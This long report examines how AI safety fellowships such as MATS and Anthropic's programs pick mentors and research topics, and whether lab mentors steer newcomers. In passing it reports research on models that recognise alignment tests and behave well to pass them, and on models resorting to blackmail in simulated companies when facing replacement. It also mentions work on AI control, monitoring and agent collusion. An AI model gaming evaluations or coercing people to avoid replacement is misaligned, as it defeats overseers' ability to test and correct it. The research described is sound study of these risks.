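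The team made the change partly because its results with sparse autoencoders were disappointing. It had spent much of 2024 on these tools, which break a model's internal activity into components that people can hopefully interpret. It made them more accurate by a technical measure, but later concluded that the measure was weak evidence of whether they were useful. On several practical tasks, the tools did no better than simpler methods.

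The team's main example of the new approach comes from a rival, Anthropic. When Anthropic tested Claude Sonnet 4.5 before release, the model misbehaved in 0% of the alignment tests. It had become better at recognising tests and behaved well to pass them. Jack Lindsey's team there weakened the model's internal representation of being tested, and the misbehaviour rate rose to about 8%. The best method for weakening it used a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did not work better.

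Nanda leads this team, so the descriptions of his MATS stream show what happened on the fellows' side. MATS's *AI Interpretability*, a page from around late 2024, describes his subject as reverse-engineering the algorithms that models learn. He puts "a high premium on deep and rigorous understanding", even if that means answering very narrow questions. By August 2025, he was telling applicants in *Neel Nanda MATS applications open due Aug 29* that he had become fairly pessimistic about complete reverse-engineering. He preferred studies of models' high-level behaviour and practical applications, and had raised his bar for basic science. The descriptions for summer 2026 and winter 2027 present the pragmatic approach as the stream's whole purpose and date his change of mind to mid-2024.

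Nanda's proposals to fellows changed in the same direction as his employer's research. But he leads the team whose plan changed, and he told MATS applicants about his new interests four months before the team's announcement. If Google had imposed the new direction, one might expect the team's plan to change first and his MATS stream to follow. The dates fit better with Nanda changing his mind and redirecting both his team and his fellows, though they can't rule out earlier pressure from Google, because the team's work had been shifting for months before the announcement.

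Arthur Conmy, another mentor on the same MATS page, works on Nanda's team and already wanted projects showing that interpretability helps with practical problems such as jailbreaks and hallucinations. According to MATS's *Arthur Conmy*, he still looks for people motivated to make interpretability useful. His interests barely changed, while the rest of the team's became more like his.

MATS reported a similar shift in Lee Sharkey, who was then at Apollo Research, a safety organisation outside the labs. He had mainly wanted to supervise fundamental research but had become equally interested in applications. His reason was nearly the opposite of Nanda's, since he thought fundamental research had made enough progress to be worth applying. A mentor with no lab employer moved the same way at about the same time, which suggests that some of the shift came from the field and not from Google. Sharkey's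 current stream still concentrates on taking networks apart, however, so a fellow who wants to do that has a better chance with him than with Nanda.

Fellows also produced some of the DeepMind team's evidence. Three examples in its announcement are MATS projects that the team supervised. In one, Constantin Venhoff and Ivan Arcuschin compared a model trained to reason step by step with the model it was built from. The two differed most at the start of sentences such as those beginning with "Wait", where the reasoning model backtracks to check its work. The original model could also backtrack fairly well, but was bad at judging when to do so. They then had the original model write the answers and used the reasoning model only to trigger backtracking, which recovered a substantial part of the reasoning model's performance.

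The Google DeepMind team anticipated the suspicion that it had changed direction to prove itself useful to Google. It answers that its researchers have "a lot of autonomy", and that people outside the labs, including Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, had argued for a similar approach. The outside support is the stronger point, because researchers under mild pressure might sincerely believe they were free. The new approach probably is more useful to Google. For instance, the team has searched the training transcripts of Gemini 3 Pro for strange behaviour, and some of the results went into the model's safety report. But the team distinguishes its approach from solving today's practical problems, since it treats today's models mainly as stand-ins for more dangerous future ones.

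Whether the change hurt neglected research depends on how many people were already doing each kind of work. DeepMind's researchers believe that curiosity-driven basic science attracts too many people because it is enjoyable, though they find it hard to tell whether reverse-engineering in particular is overcrowded. They disagree among themselves about how much basic science the field needs. One reader objected that planning for impact within ten years steers people away from important discoveries, because Newton and Darwin could not have predicted where their theories would lead.

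If that reader is right, Nanda's influence on newcomers makes the mistake more serious, since he has worked with about 60 fellows. He wrote in the older description of his stream that he wanted fellows who were excited by the same kinds of questions as he was, though he advised applicants not to try to optimise for this. When such a mentor's taste changes, he admits a different sort of person, and the fellows may never notice that they had fewer options than an earlier cohort.

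The case covers only one part of one lab. *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* lists seven safety teams at Google DeepMind, and mentors on the other teams may have less control over their plans than Nanda has over his.

### Topics with little commercial value

Some of what Anthropic's mentors offer, most clearly model welfare, is hard to explain by commercial interest. Kyle Fish, who leads Anthropic's work on model welfare, is one of 11 mentors in MATS's *Anthropic*, and Sam Bowman also lists it among his areas. Research on whether Claude has morally important interests is unlikely to make Claude sell better, and a positive finding might require the company to restrict how it trains and uses its models.

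Model welfare has been part of Anthropic's fellowship from the start. When Anthropic announced the program in December 2024, its examples of earlier research included a study of whether models trade off pain and pleasure against other goals, and one on using models' reports about themselves to assess their moral status. But model welfare is also part of the lab's plan, so its inclusion counts only against the idea that mentors always propose profitable topics.

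It is also a small part of what the stream offers. Ten of the 11 mentors list the science of misalignment as an area, and nine list AI control and monitoring. Both subjects are central to safety, but some of the work also has an obvious commercial use. Stephen McAleer, for example, is interested in anything related to controlling or monitoring coding agents, which Anthropic sells. Customers want a coding agent that doesn't secretly damage their software, and safety researchers worry about the same behaviour in much more capable systems, so it isn't possible to tell from the topic alone which concern led to a project.

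Researchers from Redwood Research and OpenAI could pitch at the session in summer 2026, so Anthropic has not always reserved it for its own plans. A company that wanted fellows only for its own projects would have little reason to share them with a competitor's staff. However, all 11 mentors MATS now lists work for Anthropic, and outside pitches may not have widened the choice of subjects much, since Fabien Roger, who worked at Redwood before joining Anthropic, studies AI control, Redwood's main subject.

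Lindsey supervised a MATS project that started with almost no plan. According to Google DeepMind, the team led by Christina Lu began with the question "What is the Assistant?" and spent a month or two trying things without a definite goal. They eventually found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to correspond to its assistant persona, which led to more practical questions, such as whether strengthening that direction would make the model harder to jailbreak. The result was close to Anthropic's interest in Claude's persona, but a mentor under orders to deliver something for the company would probably have wanted a clearer goal much sooner.

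Anthropic also publishes results that could embarrass it. In the simulated companies, fellows found that leading models from several developers showed harmful behaviour, including blackmail, when they faced replacement or a conflict of goals. Anthropic now uses the study to advertise the program. It seems comfortable with evidence that its models have serious faults, at least when the evidence also shows that more safety research is needed. None of the nine advertised projects was designed to examine whether Anthropic should build its next model.

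### Limits on models and tools

Fellows' tools also limit how closely they can follow the company's plans. Safety fellows work mostly with public models, so they are poorly suited to many jobs a product team would want done. A fellow without access to Claude's training system can't fix a fault in the next version of Claude, and one who can't see internal records can do little for most of the roadmap's security goals.

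Results from public models can still be useful to the lab. Anthropic says the rapid response method became a key part of its ASL-3 safeguards, the protections it applies to models that could help people make chemical or biological weapons. It also uses Petri to assess its new models. Fellows can produce something a company can use without having access to its systems, so the restriction is only weak evidence that their work serves the wider field.

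The restriction also affects which questions mentors can offer. DeepMind's interpretability team sees access to unreleased models and training data as a major advantage and considers it when choosing projects. The team attributes part of the success of Lindsey's team at Anthropic to such access, because the first people to look inside a new model are likely to find something interesting. If mentors sensibly keep these projects for employees, they will pitch fellows questions that people outside the labs could also study.

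Other researchers can more easily check work done on open models, and fellows can continue it after they leave. But relying on open models weakens one argument for lab mentors, that they can offer newcomers important questions nobody else can study. A mentor at a nonprofit could supervise many of the same projects equally well, and on those projects a lab mentor contributes mostly experience and judgement. Anthropic says only that fellows will "primarily" use outside tools, so some may get more access than others.

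### Mentoring as part of the job

Lab mentors would have more freedom to depart from their employers' plans if they mentored in their own time and without needing approval. In Anthropic's own program, they clearly act for the company, which funds the fellows and recruits some of them afterwards. Their position in MATS is less explicit, but mentoring there looks like part of their work, because Anthropic runs the pitch session and its mentors share an application and infrastructure. DeepMind's interpretability team likewise describes MATS projects as ones that "we supervised", and uses them to support its research strategy.

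MATS doesn't say in its description of the Anthropic stream whether Anthropic has to approve topics, or whether it reviews papers before publication. If managers had to approve every pitch, they could reject a question before any fellow heard of it. A review of finished papers would come too late for that, but a mentor who expected the company to object might still avoid the subject.

Some review would be reasonable, since a fellow's paper on Anthropic's defences could reveal intellectual property or help attackers, the same concerns that led Anthropic to redact its roadmap. It would be worrying if a lab used such a review to stop projects because their conclusions might be unwelcome. The blackmail study shows that unflattering results can be published. Finding out whether any questions were stopped earlier would require asking mentors which projects they had decided not to pitch and why.

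### Anthropic's newer fellowships

Anthropic now also uses the word "fellow" for people whose main job may be to make Claude more capable. Their programs serve the company's commercial plans much more directly than the safety fellowship does, so counting them together with it would exaggerate how much alignment mentors steer newcomers towards product work.

Of the program's five workstreams, reinforcement learning and machine learning systems are closest to the company's core business. USC Viterbi's *Apply today Anthropic Fellows Program* (2026) lists the economics and policy workstream as The Anthropic Institute Fellows.

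In reinforcement learning, a model learns by trial and error from scored tasks. Anthropic says fellows in that workstream may build such tasks to improve Claude's skills in their own fields, develop new training algorithms, or find ways to improve training data. They may also build tasks for safety training, so the workstream isn't purely commercial. Anthropic names seven potential mentors for it, none of whom is on the safety program's list for the 2026 cohorts. Constellation, a separate organisation, supports the safety and security fellows, while Anthropic supports fellows on projects to improve capabilities.

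Anthropic's *Conceptual Reasoning Fellow* describes a program that runs from January to May 2027 for experts in philosophy, cognitive science, economics, policy and law. Fellows "evaluate, improve, and apply Claude's capabilities" in their field. A philosopher might write difficult ethical cases to test the model on, and a lawyer might put together a set of questions about AI policy. Unlike most safety fellows, they get internal evaluation tools as well as access to Claude. Anthropic pays them between $100,000 and $167,000 for four months, while a safety fellow on $3,850 a week would receive about $65,000 over the same period.

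Anthropic expects these experts to identify important open problems in their fields, but it also promises each of them a "concrete, scoped project" matched to their background. So even experienced visitors start from the company's idea of what would be useful, as they do in the residency for senior technical people. This makes it less likely that safety fellows get mentors' projects only because they are beginners.

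The newer workstreams could still draw people away from safety research. In its June 2026 advertisement for reinforcement learning fellows, Anthropic said it would by default consider candidates for all five workstreams, though it also asked for their preferences. Someone who applied hoping to study alignment might therefore be offered a place improving Claude's abilities instead, and accept because they had no other offer. Anthropic said it was working to separate safety and security applications from capabilities applications in future rounds.

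## Which questions the mentor pool covers and leaves out

If lab mentors mostly propose topics that interest them and their employers, the effect on the field depends on what other mentors propose. A fellow can still study a question that no lab mentor proposes if another mentor covers the subject and has an opening. MATS chooses the other mentors and decides how many fellows each one gets, and it has published a fair amount about how it does this.

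### How MATS chooses mentors

Until early 2024, MATS's leadership picked the mentors. According to Rocket, Vaughan and colleagues, who reviewed the winter 2023–24 cohort for MATS, the leadership considered how much a research agenda might reduce catastrophic risk from AI, what trusted experts thought of it, and how experienced the prospective mentor was. It also gave credit for "exploration value", the chance that an unusual agenda might change how the field thinks.

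MATS's leadership worried about steering the field by accident. The program had about 60 fellows, and only about 500 people worked on technical AI safety worldwide, so a preference for one style of research could have changed the balance of the field. Interpretability already accounted for 52% of the fellows' final presentations. MATS planned to reduce that share and bring in outside advisors.

MATS calls its selection system a "chain of trust". MATS picks advisors, who pick mentors, who pick fellows, who often pick their own projects. MATS staff oversee each step but don't have to be experts in every branch of the subject.

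The best-documented case is the winter 2024–25 MATS program. In that round, 87 prospective mentors applied, who together wanted about 223 fellows, and MATS expected to have room for 80. To find advisors, it listed about 100 people, invited about 30 and took on the 12 who were available. They came from nonprofits, lab safety teams, policy think tanks and grantmakers.

Each advisor scored applicants from 1 to 10, suggested how many fellows each applicant should have, and noted their own confidence in the score. Advisors mostly kept to subjects they knew, and the median applicant got four reviews. As a rule of thumb, MATS accepted everyone who averaged 7 or more. It also took some applicants between 5 and 7 to make the research more diverse, partly to offset biases that its advisors might share. In certain neglected areas, it paid special attention to specialists' scores.

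Under these rules, an interpretability researcher with a score of 6.5 could lose a place to someone with 5.5 who studied cooperation between AI systems. MATS hasn't published how many mentors got in this way or what they worked on, so it is hard to tell how much the diversity rule changed the cohort.

MATS also accepted one late applicant because that person was very prominent in the field. When some mentors took fewer fellows than MATS had offered them, it gave the unused places to other mentors and to people on the waiting list. It ended up with 77 fellows.

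### Who the advisors were

MATS at first kept the advisors' names private so that the advisors could be candid. One reader objected that outsiders could barely audit the process using only general facts about them, such as how many worked on AI control, and suggested naming those who agreed to it. MATS later named 10 of the 12, and the other two asked to stay anonymous.

Two of the ten advisors, Ethan Perez of Anthropic and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind, worked for labs. Both also mentor MATS fellows, as do some of the other advisors, such as Lee Sharkey and Buck Shlegeris. MATS could hardly avoid this overlap, because the people best able to judge a prospective mentor are often mentors themselves.

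Advisors had to declare conflicts of interest, and MATS disregarded any score an advisor gave to their own application. This deals with the most obvious kind of conflict, but an advisor who also mentors is still competing with other applicants for the same 80 places, and may have strong opinions about which research is worth doing. Nanda could be fair to everyone and still give higher scores to people who share his idea of useful interpretability. A conflict-of-interest rule wouldn't prevent that, and arguably shouldn't, since MATS wants advisors for their opinions.

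The names show who had influence but not how they used it, because individual scores remain private. Outsiders can't check, for example, whether Perez rated applicants from Anthropic more generously than the other advisors did.

The published figures allow a rough test of whether advisors favoured their own subjects. Half of the 12 advisors worked on some form of interpretability, yet applicants in that area had the lowest acceptance rate. Either the advisors were not simply favouring their own field, or MATS overrode them.

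Only two advisors worked on cooperation between AI systems and only one on agent foundations, so a single person's opinion could matter a great deal in those subjects. For summer 2025, MATS kept the ten named advisors and announced five more. None of the five worked for a lab, and two, Caspar Oesterheld and Jesse Clifton, study cooperation between AI systems.

### How selection changed the mix of topics

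MATS published the number of applicants, accepted mentors and fellows in each area for winter 2024–25, and the rates below are calculated from those numbers. Evaluations are tests of what models can do or tend to do. "AI agency" is MATS's name for a mixed group of subjects that includes agent foundations and cooperation between AI systems.

| Area | Mentor applicants | Accepted | Acceptance rate | Fellows | Fellows per mentor |
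|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oversight and control | 18 | 11 | 61% | 24 | 2.2 |
| Evaluations | 14 | 8 | 57% | 17 | 2.1 |
| AI agency | 15 | 6 | 40% | 10 | 1.7 |
| Governance and strategy | 15 | 6 | 40% | 8 | 1.3 |
| Interpretability | 24 | 7 | 29% | 18 | 2.6 |
| All areas | 86 | 38 | 44% | 77 | 2.0 |

MATS accepted mentor applicants in oversight and control at about twice the rate of those in interpretability. If it had accepted the same proportion from every area, it would have had about 11 mentors in interpretability instead of seven, and about eight in oversight and control instead of 11.

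The allocation of fellows then partly reversed this change. Interpretability fell from 28% of applicants to 18% of mentors, but rose to 23% of fellows because its mentors got the most fellows each. Governance fell from 17% of applicants to 16% of mentors and 10% of fellows. Most of that drop happened when fellows were allocated, so the list of accepted mentors doesn't show it.

Before any fellow chose a project, there were already 24 places in oversight and control and eight in governance, and fellows could decide only who filled them.

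The rates don't show why MATS accepted a larger share of applicants in some areas than in others. MATS had already decided to reduce interpretability's share, and a popular field may also attract more applicants with little mentoring experience. Governance mentors may have asked for only one fellow each. The numbers are also small enough that one more governance mentor would have raised that area's rate from 40% to 47%. Average scores for each area would help separate these explanations.

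The rates also don't show that labs influenced the result. Labs care about the two most successful areas, control and evaluations, but so do other organisations. Redwood Research specialises in control, and the nonprofit METR and the UK's AI Security Institute specialise in evaluations. Nobody can tell whether lab staff had an advantage unless MATS publishes acceptance rates by employer.

### Later cohorts and the labs' share

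The number of mentors has grown much faster than the number of fellows. MATS's *Summer 2022* describes a first full cohort with seven mentors, from OpenAI and several organisations outside the labs. MATS received 115 mentor applications for summer 2025. Longterm Wiki, an online reference site, lists 57 mentors for that cohort, which would mean MATS accepted about half the applicants.

| Cohort | Fellows | Mentors | Fellows per mentor |
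|---|---|---|---|
| Summer 2022 | 31 | 7 | 4.4 |
| Winter 2023–24 | 63 | 23 | 2.7 |
| Winter 2024–25 | 77 | 38 | 2.0 |
| Summer 2025 | 98 | 57 | 1.7 |
| Summer 2026, planned | 120 | 100 | 1.2 |

More mentors per fellow should widen the choice of questions, but probably by less than the figures imply. If all 120 fellows expected in MATS's *Summer 2026* had worked in pairs, they would have needed only 60 projects, and many of the 100 mentors would have shared a project or had none.

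MATS doesn't publish how many of its mentors work for labs, but its lists of names allow a rough estimate. In winter 2023–24, at least four of the 23 mentors (17%) worked for labs: Evan Hubinger at Anthropic, and Nanda, Alexander Turner and David Lindner at Google DeepMind. They supervised a larger share of the fellows. Rocket and colleagues report that ten people advanced to the research phase from Nanda's training course, so he alone may have supervised about a sixth of the cohort.

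MATS's recent stream descriptions list 11 mentors at Anthropic, 18 at OpenAI and at least five at Google DeepMind. In a cohort of about 100 mentors, those 34 would make up roughly a third. The estimate is loose because OpenAI's list is tentative and the descriptions may span more than one cohort. It suggests that the labs' share has grown since 2023 but most mentors still work elsewhere.

MATS has moved into subjects far from the labs' alignment research. It added at least four governance mentors in summer 2024, and in autumn 2026 it opened tracks in biosecurity and in founding new organisations.

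The newer tracks are hard to compare with the older figures because control, evaluations and interpretability now all belong to one empirical track. Even a full count of fellows by track wouldn't show whether one of these areas was crowding out the others.

Mentors outside the labs also keep some subjects available after lab teams lose interest. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) announced in December that Anthropic's interpretability team had shifted from trying to understand neural networks fully to work likely to help safety immediately or within 18 months. Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier. This leaves few mentors for reverse-engineering networks, which both labs recently treated as a long-term goal. Fellows who want to work on it can turn to Sharkey's stream or to the Alignment Research Center, which looks for mathematical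 explanations of how networks behave.

### Other fellowships

Lena, whose stream had no project on cooperation between AI agents, might have done better in a different program. Pivotal's *9 weeks of mentored AI safety research in London* lists Lewis Hammond, one of MATS's advisors, as a mentor in cooperative AI. Pivotal's other mentors offer subjects such as legal tests of AI safety and how middle powers should respond to very capable AI. One of its mentors works for Google DeepMind, but most are at nonprofits and universities.

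SPAR, where the refusal project began, offers even more variety. It listed 137 projects for spring 2026, including one on how lessons from regulation in other fields could improve the screening of DNA orders.

Mentors outside the labs don't always bring different questions. In the same SPAR round, Dawn Song and Yiyou Sun of the University of California, Berkeley, proposed looking inside models for signs of deception and power-seeking. They based the project on Anthropic's study of models in simulated companies, which its fellows had carried out. If projects were counted by the mentor's employer, this one would count as independent university work, even though a lab's fellowship helped popularize the question.

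Garg labelled the research themes of every project or stream on the public lists of MATS, SPAR, Pivotal and AI Safety Camp. This covers far more of the field than MATS's own figures do, but it measures what mentors offer, not how many people take it up. If every entry counts once, a SPAR project for two part-time participants counts as much as a MATS stream with 20 full-time fellows. The count also omits the Anthropic Fellows Program, which is a large block of lab-mentored work. Weighting each entry by its number of fellows and recording the mentor's employer would make the method much more useful for judging the labs' influence.

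### Comparison with priorities set outside the labs

A mentor pool can offer a wide range of topics and still leave out important ones. Checking for gaps requires comparing those topics with a list of priorities that the labs didn't write.

*Expert Survey* (2025) is the closest match to the work fellows do. O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues, led by the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, asked 53 experts to rate 105 areas of technical research on their importance and on how much progress researchers could make. The experts rated tests for dangerous capabilities, including deception and help with weapons or cyberattacks, among the most promising. They also favoured oversight of AI agents and the study of how abilities emerge as models grow.

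Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked experts about harms instead of research areas. They used the Delphi method, in which experts give judgements over several rounds to clarify where they agree and disagree. Even assuming pragmatic countermeasures, the experts put the chance of catastrophic harm above 5% for all 24 risks they considered, and above 10% for five, including inequality and unemployment, and the centralisation of power. MIT Sloan's summary of the study also lists competitive pressures and false information among the five risks most likely to cause the most severe harm within five years.

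The table compares these lists with what the programs have published about their mentors. "Few" is a judgement based on those descriptions, since no program counts its fellows by topics this narrow.

| Topic | Source of the rating | Mentors available to fellows |
|---|---|---|
| Tests for dangerous capabilities | O’Brien and colleagues | Many; evaluations had 17 of MATS's 77 fellows in winter 2024–25 |
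| Oversight of AI agents | O’Brien and colleagues | Many, both at labs and elsewhere |
| How abilities emerge and scale | O’Brien and colleagues | Few; one MATS stream on scheming may study how misbehaviour scales |
| Centralisation of power | Saeri and colleagues | Few; an example project in OpenAI's stream, and possibly some policy streams |
| Competitive pressures | MIT Sloan | Few; probably some forecasting and governance streams |
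| Inequality and unemployment | Saeri and colleagues | Few; Anthropic's economics and policy workstream, but no MATS track |
| False information | MIT Sloan | Few; no MATS track |

The technical survey supports the existing arrangement. Evaluations and oversight, which cover most of what its experts favoured, had the two highest acceptance rates among MATS's mentor applicants and together got 53% of the fellows. MATS made those choices before the survey came out, so it can't have copied the results. The agreement would be less reassuring if the experts came from the same circles as MATS's advisors, because the two groups could then share blind spots.

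The survey doesn't identify neglected questions, though, because the experts rated importance and tractability, not how many people already work on each area.

The mentor pool has clearer gaps when judged by which harms it covers, mostly in social and political questions. MATS gave governance only eight fellows in winter 2024–25, although it has since expanded that side of the program. A subject that lacks mentors in these fellowships may still be well studied elsewhere. Many economists study unemployment, and environmental harm, another of the five risks that stayed above 10%, has a large research community. Centralisation of power through AI is more likely to be neglected, because studying it requires people who understand both politics and what the new systems can do.

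The gaps also don't match the divide between labs and other organizations. Anthropic has a workstream on economics, and OpenAI's mentors suggest work on the concentration of power, while MATS, an independent nonprofit, has no track for either. Still, a lab employee might find some of these questions awkward. A fellow studying competitive pressures, for example, would have to ask whether the mentor's employer was making the problem worse.

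The length of a fellowship probably also explains some of the gaps. Irregular's *Introducing AI Security Priorities*, a ranking by an AI security company, found that many of the most important priorities are among the hardest to carry out. They tend to require partnerships between labs and governments, or deep technical research, such as making confidential computing (hardware that protects data even while a program is using it) practical for wide use. A newcomer with 12 weeks can't set up such a partnership, whoever the mentor is. The most cost-effective priorities, such as shared protocols for assessing security, would suit a fellow much better.

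MATS's residency is a better fit for questions that need years of work. According to *AI Research & AI Safety Programs Map* (Larkin, 2026), the residency will take up to 30 people a year, so it could fill some of the gaps.

### Whether lab mentors take places from others

A gap in the mentor pool is a reason to criticize lab mentors only if they take places that someone else would have used to fill it. In any one cohort, they probably do take places from others. MATS was short of money in winter 2023–24 and had to divide a limited number of fellows among its mentors. Rocket and colleagues say the choice is sometimes between giving an experienced mentor an eighth fellow and giving a new mentor a first. If Nanda had taken nine fellows instead of ten, another mentor could have had one more.

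The following winter, MATS turned away 48 of the 86 mentor applicants whose research area it reported. Of these, 17 worked on interpretability, nine on governance, nine on AI agency, seven on oversight and control, and six on evaluations. If MATS had replaced a lab mentor with one of the 48 at random, it would have had a 38% chance of getting someone in governance or AI agency and a 35% chance of getting another interpretability researcher. Removing lab mentors would therefore have been an unreliable way to cover neglected questions. Setting places aside for those questions would work better, and MATS could do it without excluding anyone.

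The number of places can change over several years. MATS's funding depends partly on how enthusiastic funders are about each cohort's mentors, so a well-known lab researcher may attract extra money. Suppose a lab mentor takes four fellows and the mentor's reputation persuades a funder to give an extra $81,600. At Ryan Kidd's estimate of $40,800 per additional fellow, the gift pays for two of the four, and only the other two use places that would have gone to other mentors.

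Lab mentors may have helped MATS grow. But funders also became more worried about AI over the same period, and mentors outside the labs attract money too, so the growth alone doesn't show how much of it was due to lab staff.

When MATS chose mentors for winter 2023–24, it considered what each would do without its support, and thought it might add little for someone whose employer already had good ways of recruiting people. This was a reason to be cautious about lab mentors, since that description fits labs better than most nonprofits. Anthropic can pay for its own fellowship, while a small organisation with an unusual agenda may have no way to find a junior researcher except through MATS.

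Anthropic's own program is more clearly an addition, because the company funds it and MATS loses no places. Enough people apply to fill both programs. Larkin cites an estimate that Anthropic accepted about 1.6% of more than 2,000 applicants. The two programs could still compete for the strongest applicants and for the time of mentors who work in both.

In the winter 2023–24 survey, 95% of mentors said that an additional fellow would slow their own projects. When a lab mentor takes on a fellow, the fellowship gains some time that would mostly have gone to the lab. But some mentors would otherwise have mentored in a different program, so MATS only changed where they mentored.

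Fellows in that cohort also told MATS what they would have done that winter without the program. About 24% mentioned independent alignment research without a mentor and 13% with one, while 21% mentioned a technology job unrelated to alignment and 13% mentioned classes. So at most 37% would otherwise have been doing alignment research, and presumably only some of them on neglected questions. But MATS didn't ask what they would have done if the program had run without lab mentors. If only Nanda had dropped out, some of his ten fellows might have joined another stream, where their questions would have depended on which other mentors MATS had accepted.

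## What fellows pick when the choice is theirs

Giving fellows more freedom would help neglected questions only if fellows chose to study them. Several programs largely let participants choose their own projects, and their choices are some evidence of what MATS and Anthropic fellows might do. AI Safety Camp participants choose some subjects that a lab mentor would be very unlikely to pitch, but also many that a lab mentor could easily have suggested. When MATS fellows become more independent in the extension, they mostly finish the project they already have.

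### AI Safety Camp

AI Safety Camp is a part-time online program that lasts about three months. For the edition that began in January 2026, it invited people to propose projects they wanted to lead. An organiser helped each applicant improve their proposal before the organisers judged it. Other participants then applied to join the accepted projects, and each lead chose a team.

Ordinary team members therefore pick from a list, much like Anthropic's fellows. Only the leads choose freely, but they needn't be much more senior than a MATS fellow. Someone can lead a research project after one year of a PhD, or after completing MATS or an earlier camp.

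AI Safety Camp announced 27 projects for 2026, which fall roughly into six groups:

| Subject | Projects | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Stopping or slowing AI development | 5 | Possible routes to a treaty that pauses AI; organising for the activist group Stop AI |
| Governance, consumers and the public | 5 | Markets in permits for large training runs; emotional harm from chatbots |
| How models behave and how to test them | 5 | Collusion between AI agents in market games; ranking what models prefer |
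| What happens inside models | 3 | Detecting long-term planning; recurring patterns in circuits |
| Control and security of AI agents | 3 | Whether one AI can recruit others to collude |
| Concepts, theory and new designs | 6 | Agents that try to increase human power; a shared language for values |

Ten of the 27 projects (37%) are in the first two groups. A lab mentor seems very unlikely to propose the Stop AI project, which supports a permanent global ban on superintelligence. But most of the projects people chose in the first group aren't research in the usual sense. One is a YouTube channel, another is a writers' circle, and a third contacts people who campaign against the harms of AI. Only the treaty project, which models how governments might come to agree, would fit in a research fellowship.

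The camp includes a few subjects that few fellowship mentors cover. The project on permit markets deals with the pressure on companies to train ever larger models, which is close to the competitive pressures that worried the experts in Saeri and colleagues' study. But none of the 27 projects focuses on unemployment and inequality or on false information, so the project leads left two of the same gaps as the mentors.

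Lena, the hypothetical fellow interested in cooperation between rival companies' AI agents, would have found a suitable project at this camp. Helena Tran's project tests how AI agents collude in market games and whether human or AI overseers can detect it. But Lena would have had to work about 10 hours a week without pay, because the camp had no money for stipends when it invited leads to apply.

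Many other projects stay close to what labs study. In 2025, according to AI Safety Camp, at least seven teams studied the internals of models. One found that simple classifiers could detect deception about as well as a language model acting as judge, in line with a paper that Apollo Research produced at about the same time. Another studied the errors of sparse autoencoders, using Google's Gemma 2. A 2026 project searches for patterns in the output of a circuit tracer based on Anthropic's work. None of these projects needed a lab mentor to end up close to a lab's interests. Labs release models and tools that newcomers can readily use, which probably makes some questions more attractive than others.

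The 2025 teams also worked on less fashionable topics. One tried to formalise whether people could ever contain a very advanced AI, and another used virtue ethics to design a safer one. A third tested five families of models and found that belief updates in larger models are more consistent with the rules of probability. This third project is part of research on how abilities emerge with scale, which the experts surveyed by O'Brien and colleagues favoured but few fellowship mentors offer.

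### When team members become leads

Six people who joined someone else's project in 2025 led or co-led one in 2026. The sample is small, but it includes both a project each person joined and one they proposed.

| Participant | Project joined in 2025 | Project led in 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Manuela García Toro | Growing the PauseAI movement | Emotional harm from chatbots and companion apps |
| Sean Herrington | Different ways of understanding language models | Which assumptions lead to human extinction |
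| Ihor Kendiukhov | Whether larger models handle evidence more consistently | New arrangements for AI control |
| Preeti Ravindra and Evan Harris | An overseer that checks an AI agent's plans | How weak security and misalignment in AI agents reinforce each other |
| Kuil Schoneveld | Autostructures, on new interfaces for working with AI | Autostructures |

Schoneveld kept the same project, and Ravindra and Harris stayed with the safety of AI agents. The other three changed subject. Kendiukhov moved to AI control, which already has many mentors, and built on work by Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues at Redwood Research. García Toro and Herrington chose subjects that are harder to find in a lab's stream. The six don't share a preference for neglected questions.

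The organisers also affect the result. According to AI Safety Camp, one organiser, Remmelt Ellen, coordinates projects on stopping or pausing AI, and another coordinates conceptual and technical research. Ellen also leads one of the five stop/pause projects. AI Safety Camp reports that the research coordinator assessed 31 proposals for one recent edition and accepted 19. Donors can reserve gifts of at least $5,000 for a particular area, and two gave a total of $15,000 for projects on stopping or pausing AI.

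The organisers want this variety. AI Safety Camp tells applicants that its projects reflect views ranging from alignment being fairly easy to it being impossible. In its appeal for the 2027 edition, it says it is looking into projects in neglected areas, particularly on slowing down AI. A program that gave leads the same freedom but whose organisers had other priorities might end up with a quite different list of projects.

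### GovAI, Apart Research and OpenAI

GovAI, a nonprofit that studies AI governance, gives its research fellows three months to study "a topic of their choice", according to its *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Research Track*. They explore the field for two weeks and then settle on a proposal with input from their supervisors. GovAI selects applicants partly for their ability to prioritise between research directions, so its fellows may make better use of this freedom than the average newcomer.

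GovAI's research fellows seem to have as much choice of topic as before, although GovAI has changed how it describes fellows' projects. In *Summer Fellowship 2025 Wrap Up* (2025), it described fellows as conducting a project "of their choice". In *UK Winter Fellowship 2026 Wrap-Up* (2026), it replaced those words with "under expert guidance". But it had recruited that same winter cohort, in *Winter Fellowship 2026*, by promising a free choice of topic and two weeks to find one, and it makes the same promise for 2027.

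GovAI did change the rule for its Applied Track, which is for work such as communications, policy and operations. *Summer Fellowship 2026, Applied Track* offered fellows projects of their choice, though partners such as the UK's AI Security Institute also submitted some that summer. Under *UK Winter Fellowship 2027, Applied Track*, GovAI or a partner organisation pitches the projects. GovAI may have made the change because someone learning to run events or manage projects needs an organisation to do it for. The summer 2027 call, reposted in Fundit's *GovAI Summer and Winter Fellowships*, keeps the new rule and names Coefficient Giving, MATS's main funder, among the past partners.

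GovAI's team and affiliates work on topics like regulation of the most capable AI, US–China relations and the economics of AI. Its fellows therefore have supervisors for many social and political questions for which MATS has few places. But people who apply to GovAI have already decided to work on governance, and might have chosen much the same topics in a program that gave them less choice.

Apart Research, which runs short research hackathons, advertises its main fellowship with the words "Bring Your Own Idea". Teams work 10 to 30 hours a week for four to eight months to turn a hackathon idea into a paper. Apart Research says fellows lead their own projects and become first authors.

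According to Apart Research's *Understanding Apart Lab Studio*, teams first write a research proposal, and those with the most suitable ones may be invited to the fellowship. Reliable people whose proposal fails may join another team and work on somebody else's idea. A hackathon's theme can also narrow the choice before a team has any ideas. Larkin's list of upcoming events includes Apart's Swarm Alignment Hackathon of November 2026, which seems better suited to someone interested in swarms than to someone interested in AI welfare. Apart Research also presents its programs partly as a way for safety organisations to explore research directions without running a fellowship themselves.

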